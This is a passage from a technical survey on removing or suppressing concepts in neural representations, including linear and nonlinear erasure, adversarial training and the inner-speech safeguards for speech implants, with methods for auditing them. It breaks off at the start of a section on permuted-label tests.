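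*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) identifies another gap in LEACE, which compares averages over all the data and ignores the label of the task that the user has authorised. Among the 70 sentences in the example that mention a hospital, the hospital coordinate is 0.75 for those about illness and 1.25 for the rest, so a simple linear probe separates the patients from the people who work there. Anyone permitted to know that a sentence mentions a hospital can therefore recover whether it is about illness, which the eraser was meant to hide. Equalising the averages within each value of the permitted concept closes this gap, but it requires labels for both concepts.

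### Protecting permitted information

LEACE limits the total change but has no information about which changes matter. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, give the example of a program that screens job applications. Removing gender from the applicants' embeddings may also remove information about their professions, since some professions are strongly associated with gender. Their method, SPLICE, adds a second condition. If σ_z is the covariance with the prohibited concept and σ_y the covariance with a permitted label, the transformation must satisfy

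Pσ_z = 0 and Pσ_y = σ_y

Among the transformations that meet both conditions, SPLICE uses the one that changes the representation least on average. The conditions contradict each other if the two covariances point in the same direction.

In the hospital example, LEACE lowers the covariance between the hospital coordinate and the hospital label from 0.2275 to 0.165. SPLICE keeps it at 0.2275 by spreading the values further apart. But the second condition applies to every coordinate, so SPLICE also preserves the illness coordinate's covariance of 0.125 with the hospital label. The illness coordinate's values become 0.80 and 1.18 for the sentences that mention a hospital, and 0.05 and 0.42 for the rest.

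Suppose a generator writes about illness whenever that coordinate exceeds 0.5. It will now mention illness for all 70 hospital sentences, correctly for 60 and falsely for 10. A linear probe trained on the vectors still can't predict the prohibited concept, yet the text mentions it. The problem can also arise in higher dimensions, because any fixed linear readout of illness keeps its covariance with the permitted label. Anyone using SPLICE in a decoder should check the output as well as the vector.

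Holstege and colleagues also prove that a linear model retrained without regularisation on the erased vectors makes the same predictions whether LEACE or SPLICE was used. Both methods remove the same direction and differ only in where they place the remaining information. The choice between them matters when the next stage is frozen, as a pretrained generator usually is. On text benchmarks for gender bias, they report that SPLICE reduced performance on the main task less than earlier methods did. An open-vocabulary decoder has no single main task, though, so engineers would have to list the concepts worth protecting, which involves some of the same work as writing a permitted list.

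### Nonlinear erasure and its limits

An erasure method can defeat every probe only if it gives the two groups the same distribution of vectors, not just the same average. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) train a projection for this purpose. Their method, LEOPARD, measures the difference between the projected groups with maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that, with a suitable kernel, is zero only if the distributions are identical. It then adjusts the projection to reduce this distance. The engineer chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of the concept but also more of the other information. Because approximately matched distributions may still have different averages, they also offer a version that applies LEACE first.

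In the hospital example, LEOPARD would not keep any direction. Every combination of the two coordinates is distributed differently in the illness group, so the only projection that completely removes illness also removes both coordinates.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses an autoencoder. The encoder compresses each vector into a code, and the decoder restores the vector from the code and the true concept label. The training loss is the restoration error plus a penalty on any statistical dependence between code and label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code does not have to contain it. If restoration is perfect and the code is fully independent of the label, the code keeps as much information about the original vector as possible without revealing anything about the concept.

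That guarantee describes an ideal result that training may not reach. It also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the vector. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that when it isn't, removing the concept also removes some of the other information. In their simulations, a slight dependence did only slight harm.

A brain decoder's generator takes vectors from the original embedding space, so it can't use the code directly. Engineers could convert each code back into such a vector with the label set to "no illness". The restored vector would reveal no more about illness than the code does, but the decoder would turn every sentence about a fever into a fluent, false sentence about something else.

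*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper bound on what can survive. If the erased vector r reveals nothing about the label z, then

I(r; e) ≤ H(e | z)

The left side is the information r keeps about the original vector e. The right side is the uncertainty about e that remains once someone knows the label. The result assumes that the set of possible vectors is finite and that no vector occurs in both groups. Both assumptions hold in the hospital example, where the original vectors carry 1.72 bits and the bound is 0.72 bits.

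Bits are a poor measure of usefulness, so we can instead count the errors made when using a perfectly erased vector to report whether a sentence mentions a hospital. The answer must be "yes" equally often for illness sentences and for the others, or it would reveal something about illness. But 60 of the 100 illness sentences mention a hospital, compared with 10 of the 100 others. If the answer is "yes" for q sentences in each group, with q between 10 and 60, at least 60 − q answers in the first group and q − 10 in the second are wrong. That makes at least 50 errors in 200 sentences for any such q, while always answering "no" gives 70. No algorithm can get below 50, because that minimum follows from the data alone. The alternative is the compromise described earlier, which accepts whatever the permitted word "hospital" reveals about illness.

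### Erasure in EEG representations

Researchers have applied erasure to brain recordings, but to remove information about the person or the equipment rather than what the person has in mind. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) uses LEACE to remove subject identity from networks pretrained on large collections of EEG, treating each person as one category. Because LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes, the paper also trains a small neural network to measure how much identity information remains.

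The audit can't measure how much erasure harms decoding performance when the task is to detect a lasting condition. A diagnosis that never changes for a given person is a function of identity, so the direction that separates ill from healthy people lies inside the subspace that LEACE removes. This helps privacy because linear probes can no longer recover any fixed trait of those people, but it would ruin a clinical decoder that has to detect such a trait. The guarantee also holds only for people whose recordings were used to fit the eraser, so it doesn't cover new patients.

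Erasure can also show whether a network uses a concept. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) removes a property of the signal at the layer where it is easiest to read, runs the rest of the network unchanged, and measures how far task performance falls. The eraser is a simplified version of LEACE without the whitening step, so it changes the vectors more than necessary, and this extra change could cause part of any fall in performance.

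*Measurement-Gated Provenance Attenuation for Frozen EEG Representations* (Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative test of the drawbacks of removal. The goal was to remove information about a recording's source, meaning the device, electrode type or reference voltage, without retraining the encoder. Source labels alone are a poor guide to what to remove, because if one hospital uses one device and treats older patients, whatever predicts the device also predicts age.

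The MGPA method uses pairs of vectors that come from either the same event recorded by two systems or one trial processed in two ways. The brain activity in a pair is the same, so the difference between the two vectors comes from the measurement. These differences span a subspace called the gate. MGPA moves each vector only within the gate, until a source classifier gives the score expected from the unchanged part of the vector. Moving it further, to a score that favors no source, would be futile because the unchanged part would still contain evidence about the source. In one comparison, reaching that neutral score required 2.7 times as much change.

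The table gives AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Chance is 0.5. The source column shows the best score among several classifiers trained to detect the source, and the task column shows the score of a classifier trained before the correction. The MGPA results come from a one-step version on the first dataset and an iterative version on the other two.

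| Data | Correction | Source | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker, artificial source | None | 0.683 | 0.753 |
| | LEACE | 0.660 | 0.656 |
| | MGPA | 0.510 | 0.753 |
| Faces or watches, two devices | None | 0.989 | 0.728 |
| | LEACE | 0.980 | 0.728 |
| | MGPA | 0.946 | 0.735 |
| Flicker, wet or dry electrodes | None | 0.916 | 0.688 |
| | LEACE | 0.918 | 0.689 |
| | MGPA | 0.872 | 0.688 |

In the artificial test, with 81 evaluation participants, the task was to distinguish fast flicker from slow. The researchers deliberately tied the source to the task in the fitting data, so that nine in ten fast trials had one source but only one in ten slow trials did. LEACE could not separate the two, and it removed much of the flicker information but almost none of the source information. MGPA reduced source prediction to close to chance without harming task performance, because the pairs showed which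 directions belonged to the measurement.

The tests on real differences between devices and electrodes, with 10 and 21 evaluation participants, are less encouraging. After MGPA, a classifier could still identify the source most of the time. MGPA weakened the source information but fell far short of erasing it, and Aimoldin and colleagues state that it doesn't make recordings anonymous.

A further test used a classifier that had learned to rely on the device as a shortcut. When the link between device and answer reversed, its AUROC on the face task was 0.122, far worse than guessing. MGPA raised this to 0.441 and LEACE to 0.384. When the shortcut still worked, MGPA lowered the AUROC from 0.914 to 0.744. Only eight people took part in the evaluation.

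If the pairs supply no direction for the gate, MGPA returns every vector unchanged. This did not happen in any of the reported experiments, where the gates had between 2 and 328 dimensions. More importantly, MGPA never changes the part of a vector that lies outside the gate, even if that part reveals the source. This is suitable when correcting for faulty equipment, but when prohibiting a concept, removal has to take priority over preservation, because a concept that survives outside the gate is still in the vector.

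The artificial test nevertheless points to a risk in erasing a concept. If nearly all the recordings about illness also mention a hospital, an eraser trained on illness labels will remove information about hospitals too. Pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they mention illness would separate the two concepts, but researchers would have to record a person's response to both sentences in each pair.

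### Erasing a concept that nobody recorded

There are no such recordings for an untrained concept. The label z is then 0 for every vector, so p = 0 and σ = 0, and LEACE has no direction to remove. It returns each vector unchanged, even though the decoder may well reach the concept through the embedding space. The concept's direction has to come from outside the brain data, most obviously from the text or image model that defines the space.

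*InGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, does this for image generators, which turn a written prompt into embeddings and produce a picture from them. The team listed 34 terms in English and Chinese: 13 for pornography, 11 for gore and two for each of five cartoon characters. The generator's text model embeds the terms, and the embeddings become the columns of C in the projection formula. A classifier first identifies risky prompts and the terms relevant to each, so that a prompt about one character doesn't lose its resemblance to the other four.

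InGuard also avoids applying the projection at full strength everywhere. It replaces each word of the prompt in turn and measures how much of the remaining prompt lies outside the prohibited subspace. If that amount is unusually large without a certain word, the word was probably responsible for the risk. Each word's embedding p then becomes a mixture of the original and a projected version p̂:

p̃ = (1 − γ)p + γp̂

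The weight γ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the word's score increases, and equals 0.5 at the threshold. This avoids a sudden jump between no change and full removal.

The Alibaba team reports that 97.9% to 98.8% of outcomes on its own benchmark were safe. Those figures describe the whole system, which also blocks some prompts and inspects half-finished images, so they don't show how well the projection works by itself. The team acknowledges that editing the embeddings can't guarantee complete removal. A decoder that predicts a single vector per sentence couldn't use the word-by-word step, because it has no words to replace. BrainMosaic, which predicts one vector per unit of meaning, could come closer to doing so.

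In *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) locate a concept in text embeddings by comparing sentences that contain words for it with copies that omit those words. A classifier learns to tell the two sets apart using as few embedding coordinates as possible. The method treats those coordinates as sensitive and adds more random noise to them than to the others. Tsai and colleagues report less leakage and better performance on ordinary tasks than with noise spread evenly. Noise only weakens a concept, but projection could use the same sentence pairs to remove it. Replacing a concept word with an unrelated one, such as "fever" with "ticket", would be safer than deleting it. Deletion also shortens the sentence and often makes it ungrammatical, so the projection might remove information about length or grammar instead.

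LEACE itself can be adapted in this way. Only σ depends on labels, and its length cancels out of the formula, so that only its direction matters. Engineers could take a direction d from pairs of sentences, and estimate μ and Σ from the decoder's vectors for ordinary recordings without any labels:

r(e) = e − d (dᵀΣ⁻¹(e − μ)) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

There seems to be no published attempt to use this formula, or any other projection derived from text, to prohibit a concept in a brain decoder, though one may have gone unnoticed.

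### Whether brain-derived vectors put the concept in the same place

The adapted formula assumes that the concept shifts the decoder's vectors in the same direction d as in text. If the actual shift is at an angle θ to d, an ordinary projection leaves a fraction sin θ of the shift in the vector. This fraction is 14% when the cosine between the two directions is 0.99, and 60% when it is 0.8. Suppose that the groups with and without the concept are equally large and lie two standard deviations apart, with equal noise in all directions. At a cosine of 0.8, the projection then lowers the accuracy of the best linear probe only from 84% to 73%.

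The earlier toy space with horses and stripes shows how a mismatch arises. The decoder there had never seen a zebra, and a zebra's vector differed from a horse's only along the stripes direction, (0, 1, 0). The text vector for zebra, (0.7, 0.7, 0.14), has a cosine of 0.70 with that direction, so projecting it out leaves 71% of the difference between zebras and horses. Projecting out the text difference between zebra and horse, (−0.3, 0.7, 0.14), leaves 43%. The remainder is still large because the decoder can't produce the third coordinate and shrinks the other two.

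There is direct evidence that brain-derived vectors lie apart from the pretrained model's own. *Visual Neural Decoding via Improved Visual-EEG Semantic Consistency* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) used contrastive training to map EEG from people looking at pictures into CLIP's space. When plotted beside CLIP's image and text embeddings, the EEG vectors lay in a separate region. Researchers call this separation a modality gap, and it also occurs between images and text. An eraser built from words may therefore fit badly even in a decoder whose targets are picture embeddings. For such a decoder, pictures of the concept are probably a better source for d.

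A gap doesn't necessarily stop the eraser from working. If the gap is the same offset for every recording, it cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. Such an offset would disrupt a rule that acts only above a certain similarity to the prohibited concept, but subtracting μ first prevents this. A rotation, or a stretch along some directions, does change the angle θ. The plots by Chen and colleagues can't show which of these occurs, because they flatten the space into two dimensions with a method that distorts distances.

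The risk probably varies with the training method. Contrastive training only has to match each predicted vector to its own target, which it can do even if the predictions occupy a separate region from the real embeddings, so the extra loss terms in Brain2Semantics2Text should help. A ridge decoder is less likely to have this separation because its predictions are weighted sums of real embeddings, but shrinkage and a narrow training set still tilt the directions.

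### A held-out test of the assumption

Nobody can measure θ for a concept without recordings. It is possible, however, to measure it for concepts that do have recordings, while treating them as if they didn't:

1. Pick several concepts that resemble the prohibited one in breadth and familiarity. For each, delete its recordings and retrain the decoder, following the procedure for testing reach.

2. Build the eraser from text or images alone. Fix the sentences, the number of directions and the strength before anyone looks at the deleted recordings.

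3. Run the deleted recordings through the decoder, together with recordings of close relatives, such as horses if the concept is "zebra". Apply the eraser to all of them.

4. Train linear and nonlinear probes on half of these vectors to detect the concept, and test them on the other half. Do the same without an eraser, with a projection along random directions, and with LEACE fitted to labelled vectors from the training half. The last comparison shows how much better an eraser could do if brain data for the concept existed.

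5. Check what happened to the relatives. An eraser that removes zebras by making horses undecodable has failed in the way that "mosquito" did.

Probes are a better measure here than the angle, which is hard to estimate from noisy data. For example, suppose a concept shifts the vectors by two standard deviations in a 512-dimensional space with equal noise in each dimension. The shift estimated from 50 recordings with the concept and 50 without would have a cosine of only about 0.40 with the true shift. The estimate would therefore appear seriously mismatched with the text direction even if the true shift matched it exactly.

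Testing the eraser on several concepts gives a range of results, and the result for the prohibited concept may fall anywhere inside or outside that range. If the eraser works for zebras, airplanes and surfing, that is modest evidence that it works for giraffes but very little evidence that it works for illness, which has no typical appearance. A laboratory that wants to prohibit illness would do better to test the eraser on other abstract topics, such as money or religion. If the eraser fails for even one of them, the laboratory shouldn't rely on it for a concept that can't be tested.

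## Training the decoder not to rely on a concept

Erasure edits the vectors of a finished encoder. Developers who can retrain the encoder can instead penalise it during training whenever its vectors reveal the prohibited concept. Researchers have used this method, called adversarial training, to make representations of brain activity reveal less about who a person is. Speech implants pose a different problem because they may pick up sentences the user never meant to say. One study trained an implant's decoder to output nothing in that case.

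### An encoder and its adversary

Adversarial training involves three networks. An encoder turns the recording x into a vector e. A task head predicts from e what the decoder should output, for instance a word. An adversary predicts from the same vector whether the prohibited concept is present. If L_task and L_adv are the losses of the two predictions, the combined loss is

L = L_task − λ L_adv

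Training adjusts the encoder and the task head to lower L, and adjusts the adversary to lower L_adv, which raises L. A common way to do both at once is to put a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes e forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ during backpropagation. The adversary therefore learns to make better predictions, while the encoder learns to produce vectors that make those predictions less accurate.

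By the end of training, the adversary should be no more or less accurate than guessing. If it were wrong every time about a yes-or-no concept, reversing its answers would recover the concept perfectly.

The weight λ sets how much task performance the encoder gives up to hide the concept. In an example using the invented set of 200 sentences about illness and hospitals, the task is to report whether a sentence mentions a hospital, and illness is the prohibited concept. For simplicity, the encoder can either pass on whether the sentence mentions a hospital or pass on nothing. The table gives the losses in bits, assuming the task head and the adversary predict as well as possible.

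| The encoder passes on | L_task | L_adv | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a hospital | 0 | 0.79 | −0.79λ |
| Nothing | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 − λ |

Encoding the hospital gives a lower combined loss than leaving it out when λ is below about 4.4. With λ = 1, the trained encoder therefore reveals 0.21 bits about illness, and longer training won't remove this information because the encoder already minimizes the combined loss. With λ = 5, the encoder reveals nothing about illness but is useless for the task. Real encoders have many options between these extremes, so developers usually have to try several values of λ and measure both losses.

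Unlike a linear eraser, an adversary can detect non-linear traces of a concept, and the task head preserves the information needed for the task. But no theorem guarantees that this training removes the concept, and a probe trained later may detect traces that the adversary missed.

### Hiding identity in EEG features

Many wearable EEG devices send a few summary features to a server instead of the raw signal, and developers often assume that this protects the user. Gomasta, Chhaglani and Shenoy (2026) tested this assumption in *NeuroPriv*, using recordings of 36 people during mental arithmetic or at baseline. They described each stretch of EEG with 17 numbers, such as the power in each frequency band and differences between the left and right sides of the head. The task was to tell arithmetic from baseline using these numbers.

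Their system, NeuroPriv, adds the 136 pairwise products of the features, and an encoder turns the resulting 153 numbers into a compact vector. One head predicts the task label. Three adversaries, each with its own weight λ, predict gender, age group and identity. After training, the system discards the adversaries and releases only the vector. To measure how much private information remained in the vector, the team trained three new attackers on it: a support vector machine, a random forest and a gradient-boosting classifier. They reported the best attacker's score as balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy over the classes so that a common class can't dominate.

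| Target | Chance | Original features | NeuroPriv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic or baseline (the task) | 0.500 | 0.788 | 0.781 |
| Gender | 0.500 | 0.858 | 0.563 |
| Age group | 0.333 | 0.789 | 0.467 |
| Identity | 0.028 | 0.692 | 0.206 |

The original features predicted gender more reliably than they predicted the task. NeuroPriv removed most of the private information with almost no loss in task performance, but its vectors still identified people about seven times as often as expected by chance.

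Gomasta and colleagues also tried two simpler defences, one that adds random noise to every feature and one that sets the eight most revealing features to their average value. They split the data differently for these tests, so the results have their own baseline.

| Target | Original features | Noise | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic or baseline (the task) | 0.608 | 0.602 | 0.608 |
| Gender | 0.691 | 0.633 | 0.664 |
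| Age group | 0.322 | 0.415 | 0.363 |
| Identity | 0.718 | 0.594 | 0.518 |

They conclude that neither simple defence protects all three attributes, since age became easier to predict under both. That conclusion is weak for age because the attackers were already at chance on the original features, so there was nothing to suppress. Independent noise also can't add information about age, so the rise from 0.322 to 0.415 mostly suggests that the scores are unstable. The results for gender and identity are better evidence. Masking lowered identity by 0.200 and gender by only 0.027, which fits their finding that different features reveal different attributes. For example, gender depended most on theta power and identity on beta power.

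It's also unclear how much of NeuroPriv's success comes from its adversaries. An encoder that only has to separate two mental states can discard most of the signal even without them. Training the same encoder with every λ set to zero would show how much privacy comes from the task alone, but the paper reports no such comparison. It also doesn't give the λ values used or results for other values, so the trade-off between task and privacy is unmeasured. An open-vocabulary decoder has to preserve far more of the signal, so its trade-off would probably be worse.

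### Removing identity to decode new people

In *ZEBRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) wanted an fMRI image decoder that works on a new person without any training on that person's recordings. They used an adversary to remove individual differences, which should improve the decoder's output, rather than to protect privacy.

Their encoder first produces a general representation E. Further layers extract a part E_i that should be the same for everyone, and subtraction gives the rest:

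E_s = E − E_i

An adversary with gradient reversal predicts the person from E_i, which pushes identity out of E_i, while an ordinary classifier predicts the person from E_s, which draws identity into E_s. To put meaning in E_i rather than E_s, the training brings a projection of E_i close to the picture's CLIP embedding and uses a second gradient reversal to keep E_s from matching that embedding. The network also has to reconstruct the fMRI signal from E, so that the adversaries don't distort the representation too much. For a new person, the decoder uses only the path through E_i.

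Wang and colleagues trained on seven of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset and tested on the eighth, repeating this for four test people. ZEBRA averaged 71.5% on the standard CLIP score, where guessing gives 50%, compared with 62.5% for their baseline decoder. MindEye2, an earlier decoder, reached 79.2% after training on one hour of the test person's recordings and 93.0% after 40 hours. In a test on one person, adding only the adversary against identity raised the baseline's score from 63.2% to 66.8%. Suppressing a concept can therefore improve a decoder if the concept only interferes with decoding.

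The evidence that ZEBRA removes identity is much weaker. In two-dimensional plots of E_i, the points from different people mix, while in plots of E_s they form a cluster for each person. But a classifier trained to identify people might separate them even if their points overlap in two dimensions. Anyone using the method for privacy would need to test this. They would also have to delete E and E_s, since the training is designed to concentrate identity in E_s.

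### Inner speech in the motor cortex

A speech implant may most need to suppress unintended sentences about ordinary topics. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) investigated whether implants pick up sentences that users don't intend to say, and tested two safeguards. The Stanford-led study had four participants with microelectrode arrays in the motor cortex. T12, T15 and T17 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually takes away muscle control, and T16 had had a stroke. T12, T15 and T16 could still make sounds, though strangers couldn't understand their speech. T17 could move only his eyes.

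In the first experiment, the participants attempted to say, imagined, heard or silently read seven short words. Guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. A simple classifier identified 72.6% of the words T12 imagined and 97.9% of those she attempted to say. With T16, the classifier was more accurate for words she heard (92.1%) than for words she attempted (80.0%). Results varied with the person and the position of the electrodes. In the areas that responded, a word generally evoked a similar pattern in every condition, and the pattern for inner speech resembled a weaker version of the one for attempted speech.

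Kunz and colleagues then decoded whole imagined sentences in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rates were 24% for T12, 14% for T15 and 33% for T16. With 125,000 words, they ranged from 26% to 54% over three sessions with T15 and T16. The team also found that decoders trained only on attempted speech did better than chance on recordings of inner speech in all three people, so an implant built for deliberate speech can reveal inner speech even if nobody trained it to.

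In those experiments, the participants imagined words on request. To test whether private inner speech can also be decoded, the team used tasks that people often solve by talking to themselves. T12 memorised a sequence of three arrows, without instructions on how to remember them, and then moved a joystick in those directions. Before she moved, classifiers decoded the arrow at each position with above-chance accuracy. They failed when she had to remember a single arrow or a line drawing, which suggests that the signal came from silently reciting "up, right, up" and not from planning the movement. In T16, the effect was weaker and appeared only after she had begun to respond.

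In the counting task, T15 and T16 saw a grid of 100 coloured shapes and counted those of one kind, again without instructions on how. The team ran a decoder trained on instructed inner speech on the recordings, with a language model that was limited to the words "one" to "twenty" and favoured no order. The decoded numbers tended to rise during each trial, as they would if the participants were counting in words. There was no such rise when the team applied the same procedure to recordings of imagined sentences.

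The number-only model makes the effect easier to detect than it would be in daily use. With the ordinary large vocabulary, the decoder produced an average of 0.45 number words per counting trial for T15 and 2.0 for T16, compared with 0 and 0.09 for imagined sentences. Some of the counting did leak into the output, but the decoder was far from transcribing the full count.

Open-ended thought gave even less. When the participants were asked to think of something verbal, such as a favourite film quotation, the decoder output an average of 22.3 words for T15 and 9.3 for T16. When they were asked to clear their minds, it still output 5.8 and 4.6. Most of the text was gibberish. The team didn't publish it, partly to protect the participants' privacy and partly because nobody could tell whether the text reflected their thoughts.

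### Labelling inner speech as silence

The first safeguard is for implants that decode attempted speech. The decoder is a recurrent network that outputs probabilities for 39 speech sounds and a silence token every 80 milliseconds. Researchers normally train it only on attempted sentences, labelled with their sounds. Kunz and colleagues also trained it on recordings of inner speech, all labelled as silence. This method needs no adversary because the network learns silence as its target for inner speech.

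They tested this on recordings of 30 new sentences from each of three people, using the 50-word vocabulary. A trial of inner speech counted as a failure if the network output anything but silence. The new training prevented nearly all such output and largely preserved accuracy on attempted speech. The team has not yet verified the method in real-time use.

The network can separate attempted speech from inner speech partly because the neural activity for the two differs by a fairly constant offset. The team measured this offset, which they call the motor-intent dimension, by mixing attempted and imagined words at random within a session and subtracting the average activity for one from the average for the other. When they removed it from the recordings with the same projection that erasure uses, a classifier recognised the words about as well as before but confused attempted speech with inner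 speech much more often. Erasing information about the user's intention would therefore weaken the safeguard, because the decoder needs that information to determine when to output nothing.

The silence label also prevents users from communicating through inner speech. Attempting to speak is tiring for paralysed people, and the participants who used the real-time decoder preferred inner speech because it took less effort.

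### Unlocking the decoder with a keyword

The second safeguard is for implants that decode inner speech on purpose. The software suppresses all output until the language model detects that the user has imagined a keyword, "chittychittybangbang", which the team chose because it is phonetically complex and people rarely say it.

Only T12 tested the keyword. She imagined 40 sentences twice, once with the keyword in front and once without. In 79 of the 80 trials (98.75%), the decoder correctly produced text after the keyword and nothing without it. When it produced text, the word error rate was 43.45%, even though the vocabulary had only 50 words. The keyword is thus much easier to recognise than the sentences that follow it.

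Eighty trials are too few to estimate how often the decoder would unlock by mistake over a whole day. Even if all 40 sentences without the keyword stayed blocked, a decoder that wrongly unlocks for 7% of sentences would do the same about one time in twenty. The language model also treated the keyword as equally likely to be present or absent, which matched the test but not daily life, where most inner speech wouldn't follow a keyword. Assuming a lower probability for the keyword would reduce false unlocking, but the decoder might then miss the keyword more often.

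Stanford University (2025) described both methods as "extremely effective" in a question-and-answer piece about the study, but the paper calls them initial explorations and says that further measures may be needed.

Both safeguards control when the decoder produces text, but they don't limit which topics it represents. If a user deliberately says she has malaria, the decoder should write it down, and if her signals reveal a disease she doesn't know she has, neither safeguard hides it. The network also has to process inner speech all the time to detect the keyword, so private sentences pass through the decoder even when no text appears. The silence label changes what the network computes, but the raw recordings still contain the inner speech, and anyone who has them can train another decoder without the label. Of the rules set out earlier, the safeguards help to enforce an output rule that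 depends on the user's intention, but neither satisfies a recoverability rule.

### Whether people can control what they think

In Michigan Public's *These brain implants speak your mind*, Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, argues that both methods depend on more control over our thinking than we may have. She cites the counting task, in which participants couldn't stop the device from decoding numbers they didn't intend to share. She concludes that the line between public and private thought may be less clear than people assume.

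The counting result supports only part of this. The team decoded those recordings afterwards, with neither safeguard in place, so the result shows that unintended inner speech can be decoded but doesn't test whether the safeguards would block it. A decoder that requires a keyword would presumably have stayed locked while the participants counted, since counting doesn't involve the keyword.

But her objection identifies a gap in the tests. The network learned to treat inner speech as silence from sentences that participants imagined on cue. Nobody has reported testing whether it also outputs silence while someone mentally counts, rehearses a list or worries. A user could also think of a keyword unintentionally, especially one from a well-known film. And once the decoder is unlocked, it cannot separate the sentence the user wants to say from a stray remark that occurs to her halfway through.

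There is some evidence that people can control the form of their thoughts. When the team asked T12 to remember arrows either in words or as images, she said she could switch confidently between the two, and the arrows were harder to decode when she used images. But she was following an instruction in a short task, which is easier than guarding one's thoughts all day.

Erin Kunz, the paper's first author, told Weiler in *Could brain implants read our thoughts?* that an implant may pick up an inner monologue in "very specific scenarios", but that the team could not decode free-form thought. The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko told Zimmer (2025) that the output from open-ended prompts was "mostly garbage" and that much spontaneous thought isn't made of well-formed sentences. If they are right, less can leak than Farahany fears, at least with today's electrodes. These points don't resolve Farahany's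 claim about control, because the thoughts that do take the form of words, such as counting and rehearsing, are often ones that people don't choose to put into words.

### Suppressing concepts without examples

An adversary needs labelled examples of the concept it is meant to suppress. If no training recording involves malaria, the correct label is always "no", and an adversary that always outputs "no" has zero loss whatever vectors the encoder produces. Changing the encoder then can't raise the loss, so the reversed gradient is zero and the encoder trains as if the adversary weren't there.

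Developers could train the adversary on text embeddings about malaria instead. It would then recognise the concept, but the encoder would still learn only from recordings that don't evoke malaria, so training would mainly discourage vectors that resemble malaria embeddings by accident. Recordings about fevers and broken legs might work better, since training against an adversary for "illness" in general could also remove information about malaria. That is plausible, but none of these studies tests it.

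The studies do offer evidence about new examples of a familiar category. ZEBRA's adversary learned to distinguish seven people, and the resulting decoder worked better on an eighth, so something learned about individual differences seems to apply beyond the people in the training set. Training on seven people instead of four also raised the CLIP score on the held-out person from 63.7% to 72.3%, though each extra person added recordings as well as variety. Neither result shows that the eighth person would be hard to identify.

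Suppressing identity, like erasing it, could in principle also hide lasting traits that nobody labelled, such as a chronic disease. Every laboratory knows whose recordings it has, so it already has the labels. But the suppression would have to be nearly complete. NeuroPriv's identity score of 0.206 is what an attacker would get by narrowing each recording down to about five of the 36 people and guessing among them. If those five people shared a diagnosis, the attacker would know for certain that the recorded person had it. Gomasta and colleagues leave health conditions and emotional states to future work.

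The silence label is more likely to work for untrained words, because the motor-intent offset separated attempted from inner speech across all seven words in the experiment. A network that relies on this offset should stay silent when a user imagines a word it wasn't trained on, such as "malaria". But the network might instead rely on inner speech being fainter, in which case it could also silence a tired user's weak attempts to speak. The published test doesn't show which cue the network uses, because its new sentences came from the same 50 words as the training sentences. A direct test would be to leave some words out of the inner-speech recordings and then ask participants to imagine them. Other kinds of unintended input, such as a visitor's voice, may need their own silence examples.

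The keyword system needs examples of the keyword but not of the thoughts it blocks. While the decoder is locked, it suppresses text about malaria and text about the weather equally, whether or not either topic occurred in training. Once the user unlocks the decoder, the system no longer restricts which concepts it can output.

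## Testing whether the constraint holds

A constraint usually does well on the measure its developer used to build it. For example, LEACE equalises the group averages in its fitting data, and an encoder learns to defeat the adversary it trains against. To find out whether the concept is gone, the developer needs tests that played no part in the training. No standard set of tests exists, but the table lists five useful ones, starting with the vector and ending with the effect on permitted concepts.

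| Test | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Train new linear and nonlinear probes on the constrained vectors | The concept is still recoverable | A stronger probe might succeed |
| Repeat the probe training with permuted labels | Part of the score comes from the set-up | The probe may detect something that accompanies the concept |
| Change the concept inside the vector and watch the output | The decoder uses the concept | The change may have missed the direction that matters |
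| Repeat the tests on a concept left out of training | The constraint fails on an untrained concept | Other untrained concepts may behave differently |
| Measure the decoding of permitted concepts | The constraint costs too much | The damage may affect concepts that nobody scored |

### New probes on the constrained vectors

The developer freezes the constrained decoder, runs labelled recordings through it, and trains new probes on the resulting vectors. Probes trained before the constraint was added can miss a concept that the vectors still encode in a different way. Suppose a faulty constraint multiplies the illness coordinate of the toy space by −1. An old probe that reports illness whenever this coordinate exceeds 1 would no longer detect any, but a new probe would soon learn that −2 means illness and 0 means no illness.

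Linear probes come first because they train quickly and expose obvious mistakes. If a linear probe beats guessing on the data used to fit LEACE, the code probably contains an error. Nonlinear probes come next, and they matter even when the constraint itself is nonlinear, since Simai and colleagues observe that erasure with nonlinear adversaries is often incomplete.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, measured how incomplete concept erasure can be. They erased gender from the language model BERT's embeddings of biographies, and race from its embeddings of social-media posts. They then trained several kinds of nonlinear probe to recover the erased attribute and reported the highest accuracy among them. The best earlier erasure method still left that accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their own method,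 Obliviator, brought it close to chance by repeatedly reducing a measure of statistical dependence that also captures nonlinear relationships. Reporting the highest accuracy is good practice because an attacker will also keep the probe that works best.

A probe can also fail on the whole dataset but succeed within part of it, as in the earlier example where sentences mentioning a hospital still revealed who was ill. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) therefore trains a separate linear probe within each class of the permitted task. It finds that low leakage overall doesn't generally mean low leakage within each class. For an open-vocabulary decoder, the developer could train separate probes for sentences about work, travel and family.

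### Permuted labels

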